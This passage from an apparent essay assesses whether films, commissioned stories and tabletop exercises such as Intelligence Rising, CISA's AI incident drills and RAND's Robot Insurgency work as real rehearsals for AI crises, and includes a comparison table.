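Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising can greatly change players' beliefs, for instance by making them take the possibility of transformative AI more seriously. They describe their evidence for this as "facilitator impressions" and say a separate study will use surveys and interviews. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Half of the 38 games held for existing groups were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, so many players had no authority over AI.

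A change in players' beliefs wouldn't show that they had rehearsed anything, and beliefs can change without a game. Kestin and Soares found a shift after a single public event, but none of the self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk, and a fifth lowered it. Experts who play Intelligence Rising may be just as hard to persuade.

The clearest effect of these exercises, beyond participants' impressions, is a CISA guide to cooperation during AI security incidents. SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to include the lessons of its first exercise in the guide and test it in a second. CISA held the second exercise in September 2024 and published the guide in January 2025. The guide tells companies what information to share about an incident and how CISA will use that information. People who never attended the exercises can use it too. However, CISA might have written a similar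 guide without the exercises, and nobody has shown that companies with the guide respond any faster.

| Condition for a rehearsal | Film | Commissioned story | Tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who would have to act take part | Only by chance | They are the intended readers | Sometimes, but former officials and analysts often take their places |
| They have something definite to do | No | Not unless a workshop goes with it | Yes, they make decisions |
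| The practice resembles the real event | Usually in appearance only | Experts can check the technology, but not the plot | The decisions may be similar, but the conditions are much easier |
| They practise more than once | They can watch again, but nothing changes | Rarely | Rarely with the same group |
| Someone corrects them | No | Only in discussion | Yes, but the facilitator may be wrong |

Repetition is the easiest of these to improve. RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again, perhaps giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. This could show whether the tool helps, but new players would not be correcting their own mistakes. The German, Dutch and French officials could write down the thresholds they wished they had, then return in six months to face a different attack. If they still spent the first hour arguing whether it was a crisis, they would know the thresholds needed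 more work.
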